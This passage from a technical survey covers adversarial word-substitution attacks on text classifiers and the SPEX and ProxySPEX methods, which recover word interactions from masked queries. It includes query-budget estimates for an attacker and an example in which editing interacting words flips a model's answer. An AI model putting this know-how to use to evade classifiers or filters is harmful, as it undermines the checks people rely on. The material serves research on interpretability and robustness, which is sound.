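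Against the LSTM on Yelp, LimeAttack had a success rate of 11.9%, PivotAttack with a random pivot set 13.7%, and the full PivotAttack 16.8%. The random version's 1.8-point lead over LimeAttack must come from differences other than the choice of words, such as the adjustable limit on edits. The full version's further 3.1 points come from choosing the words well. This gain includes the words' separate effects, so it is a rough upper limit on the contribution of interactions. On MR, the random version did worse than LimeAttack (46.0% against 48.3%), so there the choice of words accounts for PivotAttack's whole lead of 2.3 points.

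Liang and colleagues could have isolated the contribution of interactions by running the same attack on words in the order of their first-round scores, with no second round. Any difference in success between the two attacks would show what the search gains from building sets.

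## Recovering interactions from masked queries: SPEX and ProxySPEX

PivotAttack can return a pair of words without showing whether the two interact. SPEX (Spectral Explainer), introduced by Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), estimates these interactions. It hides many words at a time, records the target model's output and works out which groups of words account for the changes. It needs score-based access and tens of thousands of queries per text. Its successor, ProxySPEX, needs about a tenth as many queries. Both methods explain predictions rather than attack the model.

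### A model as a sum over sets of words

Take one text of n words, and let f(S) be the target model's output when only the words in S remain and a placeholder replaces the rest. Any such function, additive or not, equals a sum with one term for each set of words:

f(S) = sum of I(T) over all sets T contained in S

This is the Möbius form. If T is a single word, I(T) is the effect of revealing that word while the rest of the text is hidden. If T is a pair, I(T) is the four-term interaction, also starting from fully hidden text. An additive model has no terms for pairs or larger sets.

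Suppose a made-up classifier gives the review "charming, never dull" these log odds of "positive":

| Words left | Log odds |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| charming | 2 |
| never | −1 |
| dull | −2 |
| charming, never | 1 |
| charming, dull | 0 |
| never, dull | 1 |
| charming, never, dull | 3 |

The Möbius terms are 2 for "charming", −1 for "never", −2 for "dull" and 4 for the pair "never" and "dull". The other terms are zero. For the whole review they add up to 2 − 1 − 2 + 4 = 3.

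SPEX uses a different expansion of the same function, the Fourier form:

f(S) = sum of F(T) · (−1)^|S ∩ T| over all sets T

Here |S ∩ T| is the number of words in T that remain in the text. A term is added if that number is even and subtracted if it is odd. In the example, F is 0.5 for the empty set, −1 for "charming", −0.5 for "never", 1 for the pair "never" and "dull", and zero for everything else. For the whole review, the terms sum to 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 + 1 = 3. "Dull" has no term of its own because it lowers the log odds by 2 when "never" is hidden and raises them by 2 when "never" is present, so its average effect is zero.

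Either form can be computed from the other, since I(T) equals (−2)^|T| times the sum of F over all sets that contain T. The Fourier form is easier to estimate because each term is an average over all the masked texts. A Möbius term for five words adds and subtracts 32 separate outputs, so small errors accumulate. *Learning to Understand* (Kang, 2024) used group testing to find the Möbius terms with few queries, but Kang and colleagues report that the algorithm failed in practice because it amplified noise.

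The Fourier form also measures how far a model is from additive. Over all possible masks, the variance of the output equals the sum of the squared coefficients, excluding the empty set's. The best additive model captures only the single-word terms, which in the example account for (1 + 0.25) / (1 + 0.25 + 1), or 56%, of the variance.

### How many terms are large

A text of n words has 2ⁿ terms, or about 5 × 10^64 for a 215-word review. That is too many to estimate, so SPEX relies on sparsity, meaning that only a few terms are large. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) reports this pattern in various networks and counts a Möbius term as large if it exceeds 5% of the largest one.

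Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, list three conditions that together guarantee sparsity. Terms for very large sets of words must be negligible, the output must rise on average as more words are revealed, and it must not fall too steeply as words are hidden. The third condition rules out a model that responds only when nearly every word is present.

They also counted the large terms in open language models with up to about 14 billion parameters, including versions of Qwen and LLaMA. They picked ten words from each prompt, queried the model with all 1,024 ways of hiding them and measured the score of the next word. They allowed a second kind of term, which applies if at least one of its words remains. One such term can represent redundant words like "superb" and "brilliant", which would need three terms in the Möbius form. A prompt typically had 50 to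 150 large terms.

When Lou and colleagues compared pairs of models on the same prompt, 2 to 22 of the terms appeared in both with the same sign, and 58 to 78 appeared in only one. The shared terms were stronger and involved fewer words, while the others largely cancelled out. This suggests that a proxy model could reveal a few of the target model's strong interactions but not most of its interactions. The counts may not carry over to classifiers, since the experiment covered next-word prediction with ten words per prompt.

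### How SPEX chooses its masks

Hiding words at random would give SPEX a regression problem with more unknowns than it could list. It designs its masks so that it can read off the large terms without listing the rest:

1. Give each word a random subset of eight switches. Go through all 256 settings of the switches, and keep a word in the text if an odd number of its switches are on.
2. Query the target model with the 256 masked texts and apply a Fourier transform to the outputs. This gives 256 sums, and each of the 2ⁿ terms falls into exactly one of them.
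3. Repeat the 256 queries with a chosen group of words flipped, so that the text keeps those it had hidden and hides those it had kept. If a sum contains one large term, the sum changes sign when that term's set includes an odd number of the flipped words.
4. Use the pattern of sign changes over many flipped groups to identify the set.
5. Subtract the terms found so far from all the sums that contain them, which may leave other large terms alone in theirs, and go back to step 4.

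Suppose a sum contains only the term for "never" and "dull". Flipping "charming" leaves the sum unchanged, while flipping "never" or "dull" reverses its sign, so three flips identify the pair. Testing each word this way would take 215 flips for a 215-word review. SPEX instead flips groups of words chosen using a BCH code, an error-correcting code from digital communications. For 215 words, 40 groups are enough to identify any set of up to five words, although there are about 3.7 billion sets of exactly five.

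The code also tolerates some wrong signs, which small terms in the same sum can cause. The basic decoder succeeds if the number of wrong signs plus the number of words in the set is at most five. It can therefore identify a pair of words despite three wrong signs, but a set of five only if every sign is right.

If 100 large terms fall at random into 256 sums, about two thirds of them will not share a sum with another large term. SPEX runs the procedure with three different assignments of switches, so terms that share a sum in one assignment are usually separate in another. For a 215-word review, this takes 3 × 256 × 41 = 31,488 queries, including the unflipped round.

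### Fidelity against additive methods

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on 160 film reviews of 8 to 2,047 words, mostly from IMDB. The target model was DistilBERT, and the output was its logit for "positive". They measured fidelity as R² on 10,000 random masks per review, where 1 means perfect predictions, 0 means predictions no better than the average output, and negative values mean worse predictions than that. All methods had the same number of queries, about 16,000 for the shortest reviews and 43,000 for most of the longest. The column for pairs shows Faith-Banzhaf, which fits a term for every word and every pair.

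| Words in review | SPEX | LIME | SHAP | All pairs | Terms found by SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.96 | 370 |
| 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.67 | −0.25 | 0.90 | 150 |
| 128–255 | 0.82 | 0.63 | −3.94 | – | 114 |
| 256–511 | 0.76 | 0.62 | −6.77 | – | 100 |
| 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 | – | 82 |

The perfect score in the first row is expected, because a 13-word review has only 8,192 possible masks, fewer than the number of queries allowed.

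SHAP's negative scores overstate how badly additive models fit, because SHAP values must add up to the output for the whole text but need not predict the output when half the words are missing. LIME is also additive and scores about 0.6 on long reviews. The Banzhaf value, another additive method, comes from an unweighted linear fit to random masks and therefore approximates the best additive model. It scored 0.63 on reviews of 128 to 255 words, so roughly 37% of the variance in DistilBERT's logit came from sets of two or more words. SPEX recovered about half of that.

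SPEX always sorts the terms into 256 sums, so it may miss more of the smaller terms on long reviews. The falling number of terms in the last column therefore does not show that long reviews have fewer interactions. SPEX's fidelity also falls as reviews get longer.

Additive methods came closer to SPEX on some question-answering tasks. The target was a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, and the output measured how likely the model was to give its original answer. On DROP, a dataset of questions about paragraphs, SPEX scored 0.48 and the Banzhaf value 0.44 on paragraphs of 256 to 511 words. The gap was wider on paragraphs of 32 to 63 words, where SPEX scored 0.58 and the Banzhaf value 0.29. On HotpotQA, where the method hides whole sentences, fitting all pairs did slightly better than SPEX for inputs of 32 to 63 sentences (0.59 against 0.57). For short inputs, Kang and colleagues suggest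 skipping SPEX's decoding and fitting all the small sets by regression.

### ProxySPEX and the hierarchy of interactions

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, cut the number of queries by using a second regularity, which is that large terms tend to be hierarchical. If a set of words has a large term, so do its smaller subsets. To measure this, they took the set behind each of the k largest Fourier terms, removed each word in turn, and computed the share of the resulting sets whose terms are also among the k largest. In the "charming, never dull" example, the pair "never" and "dull" scores 0.5 because "never" has a term and "dull" does not. The other three non-zero terms score 1, so the average is 0.875. On film reviews and image captions, the average was above 0.8 for every k they tried.

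This measure somewhat favours hierarchy. A single word scores 1 whenever the empty set is among the largest terms, so a list of mostly single words gets a high average whatever its pairs look like. Butler and colleagues report two other measures that also support the hierarchy, although the strictest, which requires every subset to be present, declines somewhat as k grows.

ProxySPEX works as follows:

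1. Draw random masks that keep each word with probability 1/2, and query the target model with each masked text. The number of queries is α · n · log₂(n), with α between 2 and 8.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the outputs. These are many decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones.
3. Convert the trees into Fourier terms and keep the largest. About 200 were enough for film reviews of 256 to 512 words.
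4. If it improves the predictions, fit the sizes of these terms again by regression.

Trees suit hierarchical interactions because they add one split at a time. In the example, "dull" makes no difference on average, so splitting on it first doesn't help. But after a split on "never", "dull" raises the log odds in one branch and lowers them in the other, and the tree finds the pair. If "never" had no average effect either, splitting first on either word would not appear to help. Butler and colleagues confirmed that trees do poorly in such cases, using artificial functions made of ten random five-word sets without any smaller terms.

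With DistilBERT on film reviews, ProxySPEX matched SPEX's fidelity with about a tenth of the queries. It was only about three times faster, because fitting the trees also takes time. Across the four datasets, ProxySPEX was roughly 15% to 25% more faithful than LASSO, a linear model that sets many weights to zero. The gap grew with the number of queries because LASSO stopped improving while ProxySPEX continued to improve, so an additive model loses the least fidelity when queries are scarce. SPEX became competitive with LASSO only at the larger query counts.

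### Removing the words that the methods find

Both papers used each explanation to choose the r words whose removal should change the output most, then removed them and measured the actual change, because a method can have high fidelity on random masks without finding the right words to remove. For an additive explanation, these are the words with the largest scores. When the explanation includes interactions, the best set may not consist of the words that score highest individually, so ProxySPEX finds it by integer programming on the fitted terms, without further queries.

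The additive model and the Fourier terms can lead to different choices even when removing a single word. In "charming, never dull", the best additive model gives "charming" a score of 2, "never" 1 and "dull" 0, so a search using these scores removes "charming", which lowers the log odds from 3 to 1. The Fourier terms correctly predict that removing "never" instead lowers them to 0.

On long texts, masking the words SPEX selected changed the output more than masking those selected by additive methods. On reviews of 32 to 63 words, SPEX did about as well as a model that included all pairs of words. Butler and colleagues report that the words ProxySPEX selected changed the output over 20% more than those LASSO selected. These tests mask words instead of replacing them with synonyms, and they measure changes in a logit or a similar score, not how often the label flips.

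Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model had to say whether "You should not pull the lever" is true or false, and it wrongly chose "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error mostly to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX found a strong interaction among both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing "trolley" with synonyms such as "tram" had little effect, but replacing all four words with synonyms brought the error rate close to zero.

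This is the most direct evidence that an interaction can point to edits that single scores miss. But it comes from one prompt, and the paper does not report what happens when only "pulling" and "lever" change, so changing those two words might have been enough.

### Later methods

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) identifies two sources of error in ProxySPEX. Converting a tree into Fourier terms can take time exponential in its depth, so ProxySPEX has to drop some terms. It also computes interactions for the trees rather than the target model, so any mismatch between the two carries over into the result. The paper's method, ProxySHAP, computes the trees' interactions exactly and can add a correction estimated from the trees' errors. It had lower error than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets, including text, images and tables.

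The correction doesn't always help. Thies and colleagues recommend it when there are fewer than 30 inputs, or when the number of queries is much larger than n^(k−1), where n is the number of inputs and k is the size of the largest sets considered. For triples in a 215-word review, that means far more than 46,000 queries. They also found that a linear model with added interaction terms was sometimes as good as the trees, if there were few enough terms to fit.

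Modeling interactions can also improve scores for single words. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler et al., 2026) uses ProxySPEX to choose which interactions to include when estimating Shapley values. On 14-word inputs to DistilBERT with 1,440 queries, its estimator had a mean squared error of 0.000046, compared with 0.000077 for a purely linear regression. Fitting trees without correction gave 0.00036, several times the linear regression's error.

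### What an attacker could afford

The table compares query counts per text. The TextFooler figures are averages from attacks on BERT using film-review sentences and IMDB reviews. The ProxySPEX figures come from its formula.

| Method | 20-word sentence | 215-word review |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out ranking | 21 | 216 |
| TextFooler, whole attack | 166 | 1,134 |
| Deleting every word and every pair | 211 | 23,221 |
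| ProxySPEX, α = 2 | about 170 | about 3,300 |
| ProxySPEX, α = 8 | about 690 | about 13,300 |
| SPEX | 21,504 | 31,488 |

On a 215-word review, the version of ProxySPEX that needs the fewest queries uses about three times as many as a whole TextFooler attack, and SPEX uses nearly 28 times as many. The main experiments in PivotAttack and LimeAttack allowed 100 queries per text. With α = 2, 100 queries would be enough for a text of at most 13 words. An attacker would also have to repeat the queries for each new text, because the terms describe only the text that produced them, whereas a table of substitutions can be reused.

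On short sentences, ProxySPEX would need about as many queries as TextFooler, but Butler and colleagues tested it only on reviews of at least 256 words. For a 20-word sentence, deleting every pair of words takes about 211 queries and directly measures each pair's interaction in the intact text, without assuming that interactions are sparse or hierarchical.
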